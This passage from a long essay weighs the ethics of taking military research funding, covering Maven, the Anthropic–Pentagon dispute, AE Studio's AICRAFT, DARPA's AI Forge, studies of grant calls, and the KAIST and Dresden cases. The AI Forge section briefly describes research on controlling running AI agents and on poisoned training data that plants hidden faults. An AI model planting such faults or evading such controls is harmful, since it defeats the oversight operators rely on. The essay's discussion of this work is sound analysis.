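Scandal is the most practical of them. If a missile that uses the roboticist's algorithm hits a hospital, reporters may well find her laboratory, and she will have trouble explaining that she meant the algorithm to help firefighters. But scandal is a bad guide to right and wrong, because good research can also cause it and some harmful research never does. Fear of scandal can also lead people to hide the money instead of refusing it. For example, in leaked emails about Google's AI contract, a senior scientist at the company advised colleagues not to mention AI when they discussed the contract.

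Bad money can also lead people to do bad things. Bretl and colleagues write that, at best, the leaders of both institutions helped conceal where money came from and, at worst, some people contributed to violations of international law. The roboticist would do neither by accepting an open grant for basic algorithms. But by the third year she may have four students and a programmer whose salaries depend on renewal. If the agency then asks for a version tuned to the speed and height at which a missile flies, she would find it much harder to say no than at the start.

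A researcher's reputation can suffer even if nothing goes wrong. Two Media Lab members who studied social justice resigned because they thought Epstein's money would take away the credibility their work needed. The roboticist might have the same problem with rescuers. An aid organisation that digs survivors out of bombed buildings has to persuade both sides that it is neutral, and it may not want a robot that one side's army paid for. This is a strong reason to refuse military money for researchers who depend on that kind of trust, but it hardly applies to someone who proves theorems about maps.

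Funders give grants partly to change what researchers work on. Bretl and colleagues don't think this is always bad. They praise a National Science Foundation robotics programme that set out to influence the field and did. Of the pairs of co-authors it funded, 22% had not worked together before. They ask why military agencies would be any different. For the navigation algorithm, the influence could be specific. Rescuers need it to cope with smoke, dust and shifting floors, while in a missile it has to recognise a river from above at 800 kilometres an hour. If DARPA sets the milestones, the roboticist may spend three years on recognising rivers, which would leave rescuers with a worse robot even though she had built no weapon.

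Two other sources support the point about influence. The University of Michigan's STPP (2026), a science and public policy programme at the university where Kuipers is now an emeritus professor, studied the university's partnership with Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. It concluded that money from security agencies changes the direction of whole fields, and that agencies fund work with no apparent link to weapons because they expect it to help their missions one day. In 2005 a defence contractor asked Horgan for ideas on fighting terrorism. Of the several he sent, he believed in only one, which was to circulate the writings of Gene Sharp, a political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, among populations prone to terrorism. The contractor rejected it as "too political". One rejected idea proves little, but it shows how a sponsor can shape research by choosing among proposals,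 without interfering in the work itself.

The last reason is that a grant can improve the funder's reputation. Scientists are known for their independence, and an agency that advertises their projects benefits from that reputation. Bretl and colleagues accept this when researchers share the agency's goals, but they would think twice about lending their names to an agency "whose mission includes developing new technology to wage war." Master (2020), in *The Lie of “It’s Just Math”*, makes a similar argument about mathematics. On this view, the military wants not only theorems but also access to a community and to seem a normal part of it. A video of the roboticist's machine carrying water to a trapped miner would help DARPA seem normal. How much this matters depends on what people already think of the agency. One video will not change many minds about DARPA, which already funds a lot of computer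 science, but a few hundred such projects may explain why so few people on a campus find its presence odd.

An essay published by the Social Science Research Council argues that private companies, like military funders, set research agendas and may produce things that harm large numbers of people, so it makes little sense to criticise one kind of funder without the other. This is a fair complaint about consistency. A roboticist who turns down DARPA should put the same questions to a mining company or a maker of surveillance cameras, but the complaint gives her no reason to stop putting them to DARPA.

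### Google signs in 2026

Google withdrew from Maven and promised in June 2018 not to design AI for weapons, but it removed the promise from its principles in February 2025.

A year later the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful use" of its models and drop its contract's limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at the end of the same week, saying it protected the same limits, though some analysts found large loopholes in the wording.

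Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to keep Google from agreeing to such terms. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support killer robots. Turner also drafted a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight methods, and sent it to the head of DeepMind. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign, but at the end of April the press reported that it had. In Turner's reading, the contract did nothing to prevent the use of Google's AI for killer robots or mass surveillance, and its restrictions were even weaker than OpenAI's. He resigned. He acknowledges that his account relies partly on private conversations that outsiders can't check.

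The 2018 protest against Project Maven succeeded when the contract was small and no other company's decision had made it urgent. By April 2026, a competitor had already signed, and Google had seen from Anthropic's treatment what might happen to a company that refused. Maven is therefore incomplete evidence that researchers can stop a military project, because Google went ahead in 2026 under more pressure.

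### If the defence is just

Many researchers take military money because they think their country has a right to defend itself. An opinion piece in The Cornell Daily Sun (2026) defends this view by arguing that strong defences prevent wars, because an attacker can see that it would lose more by invading than the territory is worth. It adds that when war does come, accurate weapons kill fewer civilians than the carpet bombing of earlier wars did.

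This argument is serious when applied to the navigation algorithm. An algorithm that keeps a missile on course under jamming can let it hit an ammunition depot rather than the flats beside it. If the roboticist's country is likely to be attacked, her work might save lives both in rescues from rubble and in strikes on depots. Someone who is protected by an army but refuses any part in it also owes others some explanation. Kuipers had given one by serving his two years as a civilian and being ready to go to jail.

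The argument about accuracy is incomplete, however, because it compares one accurate strike with one inaccurate strike. If accuracy makes strikes more acceptable, a government may order more of them. According to figures that Bretl and colleagues call conservative, nearly 7,000 American drone strikes had killed between 8,000 and 12,000 people by 2019, including 700 to 1,800 civilians. Civilians were therefore about 9% of the dead on the low counts and 15% on the high ones, a far lower share than in carpet bombing. But some of those strikes would probably not have happened if the United States could only have sent bombers or troops.

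The larger difficulty is that a just cause justifies only some uses of a missile, while the roboticist's work serves all of them. Researchers on both sides of most wars have believed that their own side was defending itself. The roboticist has to form a view of her government and of the allies to whom it sells weapons. If her view is favourable, the reply succeeds, and I can't see that she does wrong by taking the grant. Pacifists like Kuipers will disagree, but they disagree with her about research funding because they disagree with her about war.

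### If someone else will do the work

On 25 November 1983 the computer scientist Heliotis (1983) posted a short message, *How to Decrease the Chances of Total Destruction*, on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Heliotis suggested that computer scientists could slow down "the technology of death" by refusing money from military funders such as DARPA. Someone replied the same evening that if the military is foolish enough to pay for research that does it no good, a scientist helps humanity by taking the money. They added that if one scientist turns the money down, another will accept it, read the first one's publications and continue the work.

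The argument about wasting the military's money doesn't help the roboticist, because her algorithm works. The argument about replacement is much stronger, and Maven supports it. After Google left, other companies took over the work, above all the data firm Palantir, and the Pentagon expanded Maven into a system that its forces use to help choose targets. The remark about publications is also awkward for Kuipers, because he kept publishing his research on robot maps, which a missile engineer could read for free. Wiener's refusal was more consistent in this respect, because he withheld the paper itself. Kuipers's refusal makes more sense as a testimony than as a way of keeping knowledge from the military.

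Still, the effect of a refusal depends on how hard the person is to replace. If five other laboratories could develop the algorithm equally well, the roboticist's refusal might delay the missile by a few weeks. If only one other laboratory could, and it would need two more years, her refusal would delay the missile by two years. Turner relied on this difference when he planned his campaign. He judged that Google would not mind losing 100 ordinary research engineers but might listen if about ten people who were very hard to replace threatened to leave.

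If somebody else would do the work anyway, a roboticist who accepts military money does little good as well as little harm. She can't consistently claim that the missile would get its guidance without her but that the fire brigade's robot depends on her.

There is also a moral objection, which doesn't depend on how replaceable she is. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that works on them. If he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with much more zeal. If only consequences count, George should take the job. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do, as opposed to what others do when they stand aside. Most people accept this responsibility in other cases, and wouldn't excuse a prison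 guard for a beating because the next guard would have hit harder.

Williams didn't claim that consequences never matter, and they matter more when the work is less clearly wrong, as the roboticist's is compared with making nerve gas. If she considers the missile wicked, the fact that a rival would build it is a poor excuse. But if she only has doubts about the missile and is sure about the rescuers, it seems reasonable for her to give that fact some weight.

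### If refusal gives up influence

People who take military money may be able to change what the military does with it, because they attend its meetings and its officers know them. Arkin persuaded an initially reluctant Army to pay for software meant to stop robots from committing war crimes. The military has sometimes even funded work on alternatives to military force. In 1968 DARPA gave a grant to Gene Sharp, whose books on nonviolent resistance have reportedly inspired movements that toppled governments in Serbia, Georgia, Tunisia and Egypt. Sharp defended the grant, arguing that defence departments should fund research into alternatives to violence. Horgan agrees with him and does not regard all military-funded work as immoral.

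If the roboticist joins DARPA's programme, she could argue for tests in burning buildings, insist on open publication, and tell the programme manager when the algorithm is likely to confuse one street with another. She would lose these opportunities by refusing the money.

But people often have less influence inside an organisation than they hope. In 1972 the US Air Force put John Bradley, one of its computing specialists, in charge of testing a network that was supposed to warn of a Soviet missile attack. He found its computers outdated and too unreliable, and told his supervisor. His superiors criticised him, had him transferred and eventually dismissed him. Turner spent about three months arguing from inside Google. He thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but the company signed.

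Insiders may also change their minds without noticing why. Gupta (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, summarises a survey of American AI professionals by three researchers at Georgetown University. Those who had worked with the Defense Department or received its money viewed the Department more favourably than other respondents did. Gupta suggests that they may have learned that the work was worthwhile or got used to it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations, and only about 4% of the people contacted responded.

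Refusal can bring influence as well. Parnas probably influenced the debate about missile defence more by leaving the panel than he would have by staying, because an expert who gives up $1,000 a day to say that something won't work is hard to dismiss. But he had to join the panel before he could resign, and a researcher who follows Kuipers's rule has nothing to resign from. Such a researcher can influence others only by the example of refusing.

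### Arkin on complicity

Arkin thought the dispute about money missed a deeper problem. In *Military robotics and the robotics community’s responsibility* (2011), he told roboticists to acknowledge their complicity in military robots "whether or not they accept funding directly from the military." He argued that any valuable idea will eventually be used in a military system, so roboticists share responsibility for what happens and should lead the public discussion, through professional societies and in forums such as the United Nations and the Red Cross.

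Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, reached a similar view from her own experience. In *Why I took military funding*, Bryson (2016) recalls a woman asking her how she could do work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson answered that she put all her code online for anyone to use, so she might already be affecting who got bombed. She thought anything useful could be put to good or bad use. The woman shouted that this was why she herself studied the evolution of language, which was no use for good or bad purposes.

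Arkin and Bryson are right that turning down DARPA would not keep the navigation algorithm out of missiles. But if everyone whose ideas end up in a weapon is complicit, so is the teacher who taught the missile's designer trigonometry, and we can no longer use the word to distinguish the roboticist from the engineer who fits her software to a warhead. Responsibility surely depends on how close the work is to the weapon, what the researcher could foresee, and what she was trying to do. Taking the money can change all of these, because she would learn what the sponsor wants, adapt her work to its milestones and lend it her name. A roboticist who publishes the same algorithm with a civilian grant has done less to help the military.

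The claim that roboticists without military funding are complicit too is convenient for Arkin, who has an Army grant. But his practical conclusion doesn't depend on it. Roboticists should take part in the debate because they know what the machines can and can't do, and they can explain more easily than a diplomat how a sensor confuses a shovel with a rifle. It is less clear whether they should lead the debate, since many of them earn their living from the research under discussion. Kuipers has less to lose when he speaks about that research because he refuses military money.

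### Knowing, speaking and refusing

People who argue about military money often conflate three duties that demand very different things of researchers: finding out what the work is for, saying so openly, and refusing the money.

A roboticist can find out with little effort what a project is for. She can read the whole call for proposals, including the parts about the military need. She can ask the programme manager who will receive the software, who has offered to pay for the next stage, and what the final test will be. It would help her to learn that the recipient was a fire service in Ohio, and even more to learn that it was an office that buys missiles. Calling the project basic research doesn't answer these questions. In the survey that Gupta summarises, unclear use and the fear of causing harm were among the main sources of unease about working with the Pentagon. Most respondents would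 have joined a humanitarian project, and most would have declined one for the battlefield.

A professor who is free to turn down a military grant can at least be expected to read what it is for. Some researchers would object that an elected government decides what weapons are for, and that a roboticist has no special competence to second-guess it. This objection has some merit, but the same argument would excuse soldiers from judging their orders, and the law expects even soldiers, who are under military discipline, to recognise a plainly criminal order. Since nobody can foresee every use of an algorithm, the professor's duty extends only to what a reasonable amount of asking would reveal. The replies about just defence, replacement and influence don't give her a reason not to ask. Each depends on the answer, because she can't judge whether a use is just, or whether she could influence it,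 without knowing what it is.

Arkin proposed the duty to speak, and he thought it bound both those who take military money and those who don't. In *Military funding in mathematics*, William Thurston (1987), one of the leading geometers of his time, had complained of an atmosphere in which mathematicians dismissed questions about the wider society as unprofessional or political. He accepted that people would reach very different conclusions, but he thought a society only works if its members care about more than their narrow interests. A roboticist might fulfil the duty by telling her students who is paying and why before they join the project, and by stating in her paper that the method would also suit a missile. A contract that lets the agency block publication would restrict this, which is a reason to examine that clause more closely than the budget. Speaking can also have serious consequences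 for the speaker, as Bradley discovered. A quiet refusal doesn't fulfil the duty, because nobody would have learned anything from Kuipers's refusal if he had simply never applied to DARPA.

A roboticist has a duty to refuse a military grant only in some cases. She should turn it down if she considers its purpose wrong, or if the agency won't tell her enough to judge and the likely uses are grave. She probably has no such duty if the programme is for search robots, the results are open, and she has no strong objection to her country's use of force. If the agency later asks for a missile version, she has to decide again. Kuipers's blanket refusal goes further than duty requires, and his remark about virtuous research suggests that he would not condemn everyone who decides differently. Other academics have gone further than Kuipers and boycotted whole institutions over weapons research.

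Refusing military money is also harder for some researchers than for others. Kuipers was at the start of his career when he gave it up, but he was free to choose another subject. A doctoral student whose stipend comes out of a supervisor's DARPA contract may learn the contract's purpose only after moving cities, and can't refuse the money without losing a supervisor, an income and, for some foreign students, a visa. The supervisor who signs the contract should therefore be the one to ask what it is for, and should tell the student before the student accepts the place.

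## DARPA-funded AI alignment research and the appeal to basic research

In early 2026 the software company AE Studio offered to spend DARPA funding on other people's ideas about AI alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend them to have. As far as AE Studio knew, DARPA had never before dealt directly with alignment researchers. The company announced its offer on an online forum where many of them discuss their work.

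The project, AICRAFT, is based on the premise that these researchers have more ideas than time to test them. AE Studio planned to choose six researchers based on 500-word abstracts and lend each one a team of engineers for two weeks. The engineers would work at least 60 hours, while the researcher would spend about four, mostly planning the work and watching a demonstration at the end of each week, and would receive $1,000. AE Studio wanted risky ideas that no employer or other funder would support, and promised to recommend the best pilots to DARPA for another three months. Applications closed on 27 March.

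Twelve weeks of engineering won't change an army, but AE Studio hoped that a successful trial would persuade the government to invest in alignment on a scale that charities can't match. It argued that the armed forces particularly need this research because they can't use a system that pursues hidden goals or behaves differently once conditions change.

### An objection and two replies

One reader, who described themselves as strongly anti-war, replied that the offer didn't belong on a forum about AI safety. They compared it to an oil company recruiting people at an environmental conference to make drilling greener. In their view, armed forces are about the most dangerous users AI could have, so making AI serve them more faithfully doesn't make the world safer. They wanted AI to have firm moral principles of its own, such as peace and respect for the law. They also thought the United States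 was breaking international law in Iran and Venezuela, and that AE Studio should have acknowledged the moral problem.

The first reply was that AICRAFT fell under budget category 6.1, basic research, the same kind of work that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, funds. DARPA's more applied work falls under categories 6.2 and 6.3. On this argument, unless readers wanted all basic research on alignment to stop, their values gave them no reason to oppose the project.

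Calling the research basic doesn't answer the objection, because the reader was worried about who was paying and who would use the results, not about how applied the work was. A civilian agency and a military one can fund the same experiment with different plans for it. The category is also poor evidence of what a project is about, since the Army funded Arkin's ethical governor as basic (6.1) research.

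A second reply accused the reader of caring more about staying blameless than about consequences. It argued that the military will build AI whether or not alignment researchers help, so if they stay away, the military will rely on whoever is left and end up with less well-aligned AI. It also dismissed the idea of giving AI moral principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal.

The remark about wishes is too hasty, because Briggs and Scheutz wrote rules that let a small robot refuse an unsafe order, and AI companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. These methods are fallible, but so are the methods for making AI follow its users' intentions. The two aims can also conflict, since a drone that perfectly followed its commander's intentions would obey an order to fire on prisoners.

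### AI Forge

On 1 June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched a much larger programme, AI Forge, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI models. The office has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

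DARPA's launch statement, *AI Forge* (2026), divides the research into three areas. Interpretability means understanding why an AI system behaves as it does. Control means keeping the system within the limits its operators intend. Adversarial robustness means keeping it working under attack.

Eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies helped choose the research problems at a workshop in January, and universities could then apply to solve them. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for university teams, sets out 15 problems. One is to build models that recognise when a task is beyond their abilities and stop to ask for guidance. Another is to correct an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of actions by itself) while it is running, for example by taking away one of its tools. A third concerns poisoned training data. An enemy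 who plants a few files among the vast number a model learns from may be able to give it a hidden fault that appears only in certain situations.

A hospital could use solutions to any of these problems, but DARPA is open about having military users in mind. The guide begins with the spread of AI into "warfighting functions", where systems may have to act faster than people can supervise them. Engineers must be able to correct a running agent without degrading "mission performance". DARPA also takes the position that the operational benefits of systems that go on learning after deployment outweigh the risks. It has therefore settled, before anyone applies, a question that a safety researcher might well want to investigate.

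In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, DARPA expected to pay between $750,000 and $3 million or more for each project, over up to a year. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online platform, gives the first-round cap as $1.5 million per project in *About AI Forge*. In October the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced an agreement to work with the National Science Foundation. Its press release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, lists $40 million next to AI Forge's name. If all of that went to universities at the first-round cap, it would pay for about 26 projects.

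Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, issues the calls and negotiates contracts with the winners, but a Governing Council decides which teams may pitch their ideas and which get the money. The teams demonstrate their results to the same council a year later. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, 11 of which are military or intelligence bodies, including Cyber Command and Special Operations Command. AI companies that take part can "expand national security credibility", according to the programme's web page, DARPA's *AI Forge*.

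By August, 129 institutions had joined and no project had started. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives a new list of nine problems for the second round and includes a fourth area, AI assurance, which is about justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change.

### Would staying away make military AI less safe?

The second reply to the anti-war reader extends the argument that somebody else will do the work. If a roboticist refuses to improve a missile's navigation, her replacement builds much the same missile, but if an alignment researcher refuses, her replacement may build something more dangerous than she would have. For example, a drone's software might mistake school buses for troop carriers at dusk, and an interpretability specialist might find the fault before anyone used the drone. If she has turned down the money and nobody else has her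 skills, the fault may remain until the drone attacks a bus.

The premise that the military will go ahead anyway is also well supported. The military is already putting AI into its operations, and OpenAI and Google signed contracts with the Pentagon in 2026.

This argument fits badly with AE Studio's own case for AICRAFT, which was that the armed forces can't field AI that behaves unpredictably. If that is true, researchers who stay away would delay military use of AI, which is what the anti-war reader wanted. If the armed forces would field unpredictable AI anyway, they need reliability less than AE Studio claimed. An army would probably use unreliable AI for some tasks and wait for the technology to improve before using it for others. Alignment research would then make the existing uses safer and new ones possible.

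Suppose an army uses an AI system on 100 missions a year, and the system misbehaves on 5% of them. Researchers then reduce that rate to 1%. If the army still runs 100 missions, the system misbehaves on one instead of five. But if the army now trusts the system enough to run 1,000 missions, the system misbehaves on ten, twice as many as before the improvement. This count leaves out missions that may have been morally wrong even though the system worked perfectly.

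DARPA's hypothesis for the programme is that research of this kind can "accelerate the adoption" of AI by industry and federal agencies. Someone who thinks most of the extra missions would be justified can welcome this wider use, but someone who shares the reader's view of American foreign policy can't, and improving the technology's reliability won't settle their disagreement.

The argument also supports doing alignment research more strongly than it supports taking military money for it. The Pentagon can use a published method even if a civilian grant funded the work. Military money makes the most difference when nobody else would pay. AICRAFT looked for ideas that fit this description, and AI Forge is meant to cover problems that companies neglect because they offer no quick profit. An applicant could test whether anyone else would pay by sending the same proposal to a civilian funder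 first.

### Battlefield uses in calls for basic research

The appeal to category 6.1 assumes that military agencies treat basic research as separate from weapons. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined how the agencies describe basic research when they offer funding. The researchers started with 46,175 calls for proposals from the US government's public grants database, issued between late 2007 and late 2023, and kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department. They then dropped everything that wasn't a PDF, since most of the other files held budgets, worksheets and instructions, which left 7,187 documents.

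The researchers used three tools to help decide what to read. A search engine let them search for keywords and filter the results by date or agency. A second program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, usually the year, which revealed programmes that the Pentagon repeats. A topic model sorted passages into 40 themes by which words tend to appear together. The researchers then read selected calls closely, concentrating on three recurring programmes of basic research and on DARPA's calls about AI for the battlefield.

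In the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which supports university scientists, the Pentagon asks in bold type for "blue sky" research. It gives the usual definition of basic research and immediately adds that the work must be "related to long-term national security needs". One suggested topic is brain-machine interfaces that would help integrate soldiers with AI agents. In 2016 the programme's aim for such interfaces was to help people recover from brain injuries.

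Other calls are more specific. The Army Research Office invited historically Black colleges and universities to study lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and suggested that it could support "field artillery targeting". Another call offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things" that would operate faster than people can, and included a path to applied funding.

Some of these examples count more strongly against the distinction than others. Almost any science could meet a "long-term national security need", so that phrase may have little effect on what a fellow studies. The lidar call, however, names artillery as a use, so a physicist who reads it and applies can't later claim not to have known.

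### One small problem

Widder and colleagues also noticed a pattern they call "one small problem". An agency praises a method, points out that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and offers money to fix this. In a 2011 call, funders complained that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" better than average people with emotions. In a 2021 call, funders acknowledged the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, at games such as chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. Such calls give researchers an interesting scientific question and the agency a method that works in the conditions it cares about.

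AI Forge fits the pattern closely. DARPA opens its launch statement by praising the "breathtaking pace" of commercial AI, then says that many problems important for national security remain underexplored. But an agency that funds cancer research could follow the same pattern by praising a drug, noting that it fails in some patients, and funding research into why. The pattern shows that a funder is steering the work, and whether that is a reason for concern depends on where the funder is steering it.

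Researchers influence the agencies too. New techniques appeared in funding calls soon after they became fashionable in universities. In 2018 one call referred to the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and several calls excluded proposals that used it. By 2024 the Vannevar Bush programme was promoting AI in its topics on applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science. Widder and colleagues describe this as mutual enlistment. If they are right, a researcher who exaggerates what a method can do may help create the military demand that she later finds troubling.

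### The Crusher and the line around weapons

Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research money from the Defense Department. By default, its policy requires that researchers be free to publish their results. Semi-autonomous units outside the academic departments may do restricted work, and the departments themselves can get exceptions.

Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science has distinguished weapons research from other military research. It put the Crusher, a driverless tactical vehicle, in the second group because the university itself did not add any weapons to it.

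This test is weak because someone else can fit a gun to the vehicle once researchers have done the hard part, which is getting it to cross rough ground without a driver. The school has reason to distinguish a vehicle that carries water to a patrol from one that shoots. But to know which kind the Crusher was, a researcher would have to ask what the Army wanted it for. The university's publication rule wouldn't help her, because a team can publish every detail of a vehicle that the Army means to arm.

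### What a study of grant calls cannot show

A funding call describes what an agency hopes to buy. Widder and colleagues did not examine the resulting contracts, the research or its eventual use, and they suggest studying contracts to extend the work. Some of the lidar researchers, for example, may have spent their grants measuring forests. They also chose documents that would show how the Pentagon talks about AI and war, and they describe the results as indicative, so the sample cannot be used to calculate what share of basic research calls mention a battlefield.

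The military wording may be meant partly to satisfy people inside the government. In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress relaxed the rule a year later, but officials who want to fund mathematics still have good reason to cite a military use. If that explains the wording, the wording is weaker evidence of how the agency will use the results, though it still shows how the agency justifies the expense.

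Widder and colleagues argue that the word "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room", a way to think of their work as unconnected with war. This claim is harder to support from the grant calls, because they don't record what applicants think. The first reply to the anti-war reader is at least one example of someone using the category this way, and there are probably others.

### What the distinction is worth

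The case for treating basic research differently depends on how many other people have to make decisions before the research can hurt anyone, not on the purity of the sponsor's motives. Before a theorem about how neural networks learn can contribute to a death, somebody has to see a military use for it, somebody has to pay for the development, engineers have to build the weapon, and an officer has to order an attack. Each of them knows more about the attack than the mathematician who proved the theorem did, and each could refuse. Doctors, car makers and critics of the military can use the theorem too.

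The Pentagon's website quotes a report by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, that describes basic research as a fund from which all practical uses of knowledge must draw. A military agency that pays for basic research anyone can use may do civilians more good than it would by spending the money on missiles. Military funding also doesn't necessarily stop researchers from criticising it. Gururaja acknowledges that it supports part of his own work, yet he co-wrote one of the more critical studies of it.

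The same quotation also explains why a military agency pays into the fund, since the agency expects to draw on it. Still, this is a good defence of research that is both general and open, like the mathematician's theorem. The lidar project might be open, but it isn't general if the team tunes its instrument for artillery. If a project is general but secret, only the sponsor benefits. The moral difference therefore comes from generality and openness, which the label "basic" indicates only roughly. The label is a better sign of them in pure mathematics than in alignment, where the sponsor often wants a particular kind of system to behave.

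DARPA calls AI Forge "fundamental research", but that phrase is an even rougher guide to whether work has a military purpose. A 1985 presidential directive defines it as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The phrase therefore describes how open the work is, and such work can still have a military purpose.

### What to check before accepting

One way to examine a funding call's stated aims is to remove the military references and see whether the technical problem still makes sense. Getting a model to admit uncertainty clearly does. Correcting an agent without slowing down a fast mission makes less sense without them, because the mission determines how much delay is acceptable. Applicants to AICRAFT also had to consider DARPA's plans as well as those of the intermediary, AE Studio. One reader asked who would decide whether to expand the programme, and what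 larger plan the pilots would serve. AE Studio explained that it evaluated the proposals itself and was open to many kinds of ideas, but this does not show what DARPA plans to do with the results.

Publication rights depend more on the contract than on the announcement. AI Forge's projects must qualify as fundamental research, which is reassuring, but DARPA also asked universities whether they could handle classified work. A researcher should find out whether the sponsor can review or delay a paper, whether the terms would change if the project were extended, and who may take part. According to GovSignals, every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and get approval before the team can pitch with them. A supervisor could therefore win a grant that one of her students can't work on.

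Ownership determines who can use the results. AI Forge wants teams to release their work under Apache 2.0 or a similar licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. That protects the hospital's access, but it also means that the researcher can't stop a weapons maker from using her code. She must also declare any of her earlier work that the project relies on. According to the AICRAFT announcement, each researcher would receive a final report. One reader pointed out that the most valuable result might be code or data, and asked whether it would belong to the researcher, AE Studio or the government.

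The best way to judge whether research is basic may be to ask who is expected to fund its next stage. DARPA asked universities for evidence that their earlier research had led to licences, work with small businesses or a place in a "Program of Record", a programme with its own line in the defence budget. AICRAFT's best pilot projects would go back to DARPA. An applicant who asks the programme manager who will fund the next stage should get the answer in writing. The claim that the work is basic is more believable if no military office has shown interest in the results.

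## Universities deciding on military research: KAIST, Dresden and the UK alliance

A researcher who turns down a military grant decides only for herself, but a university that does so also decides for colleagues who wanted the money. When a university signs an agreement with a defence ministry, it associates all its staff with the ministry, including those who object. Universities can also do things that a single professor can't, such as setting up a committee to examine contracts or inviting arms companies to a careers fair.

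Rees (2026), in *Defence Research in European Universities*, argues that universities often confuse three questions: what they should do, what they are entitled to do, and how they should decide. Rees, a vice-provost at University College London (UCL), thinks they mostly discuss how to decide, and that better procedures can't settle a disagreement about what a university is for. Some staff want "clean hands", meaning that a university may study weapons but should not help to build them. Others want "critical engagement", because they think somebody will build the weapons anyway and researchers who take part can at least raise ethical questions. Individual researchers have the same disagreement about their own grants, but each can act on a different answer, while it is much harder for a university to have two policies.

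### The KAIST boycott

On 20 February 2018, KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. According to local news reports summarised by Fortune (2018), the centre aimed to create software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year.

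Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, began asking KAIST about the centre in early March. He did not get the assurances he wanted, so he organised a boycott. In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, Walsh and colleagues (2018) declared that they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The 57 signatories came from 30 countries and included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Noel Sharkey, Stuart Russell and Lucy Suchman. Benjamin Kuipers, who personally refuses military funding, also signed.

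The boycott covered all of KAIST, so a researcher there who used AI to read X-rays would have lost foreign partners over a centre she had nothing to do with. That is unfair to her, but the signatories had no say in KAIST's contracts, and its president was more likely to listen to them if the university's 60 AI professors were worried about their own collaborations.

KAIST's choice of partner, the Hanwha group, added to the concern. Walsh and colleagues pointed out that Hanwha was involved in producing cluster munitions, which more than 100 countries had agreed to ban, and that Norway had excluded Hanwha from its state pension fund for this reason. South Korea had not joined the ban. In 2015 Hanwha had also bought Samsung Techwin, which had developed the SGR-A1 sentry robot.

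KAIST responded after a journalist contacted it. In a statement quoted in Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, it promised not to do research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh said this left "some questions unanswered". According to his information, the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* reports that he consulted the other signatories, who accepted the promise and ended the boycott.

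The signatories got the limited commitment they had asked for. A submarine that finds its own way to a patrol area, recognises a warship and waits for permission to fire is arguably under meaningful human control. KAIST could develop nearly all of it without breaking its promise, and someone else could later remove the need for permission. The signatories also did not ask KAIST to end its partnership with Hanwha, allow inspections, publish contracts or report later on the centre's work.

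It is unclear what the centre worked on afterwards, so the boycott's only clear result is a public promise. That promise still has some value, because a KAIST engineer told to build a weapon that fires by itself could refuse and quote the university's president.

### A drone engine in Dresden

KAIST's critics had to learn about the centre from newspapers. The Technical University of Dresden (TU Dresden) has an ethics panel that can examine a project with possible military uses before the university approves it. Most of what the public knows about the panel's hardest case comes from leaked documents, which the Berlin newspaper taz describes in detail in *Rüstungsforschung an Hochschulen*.

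In 2025 Elbit Systems, Israel's largest private arms company by revenue, asked TU Dresden to test a Rotax 914, the piston engine that powers its Hermes 900 drone. The university has a chamber that reproduces the low pressure and cold several kilometres up, where researchers run an engine to see whether it ices up or cuts out. According to TAG24's *Streit um fragwürdigen Auftrag*, Elbit wanted to know why the drone's engines lose power above a certain height. It agreed to pay just under €30,000, less than a ten-thousandth of the outside funding the university received in a year.

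An engine is not a weapon, but Elbit advertises the Hermes 900's ability to attack targets, and the Israeli military has used the drone in Gaza and Iran. Elbit also advertises it for fighting forest fires and rescuing people at sea. A roboticist who publishes a navigation algorithm can't know everyone who will use it, whereas the Dresden panel knew the customer, the aircraft and the problem the customer wanted to investigate. The panel still couldn't know every use, because Elbit has sold the drone to at least 12 countries.

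The panel, the Commission on Responsibility in Science, has 16 members and can voice concerns about a project but can't stop it. In February 2026 nearly all the members voted to voice concerns about this one. They discussed the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, and their minutes record the view that Germany must not help keep such a conflict going.

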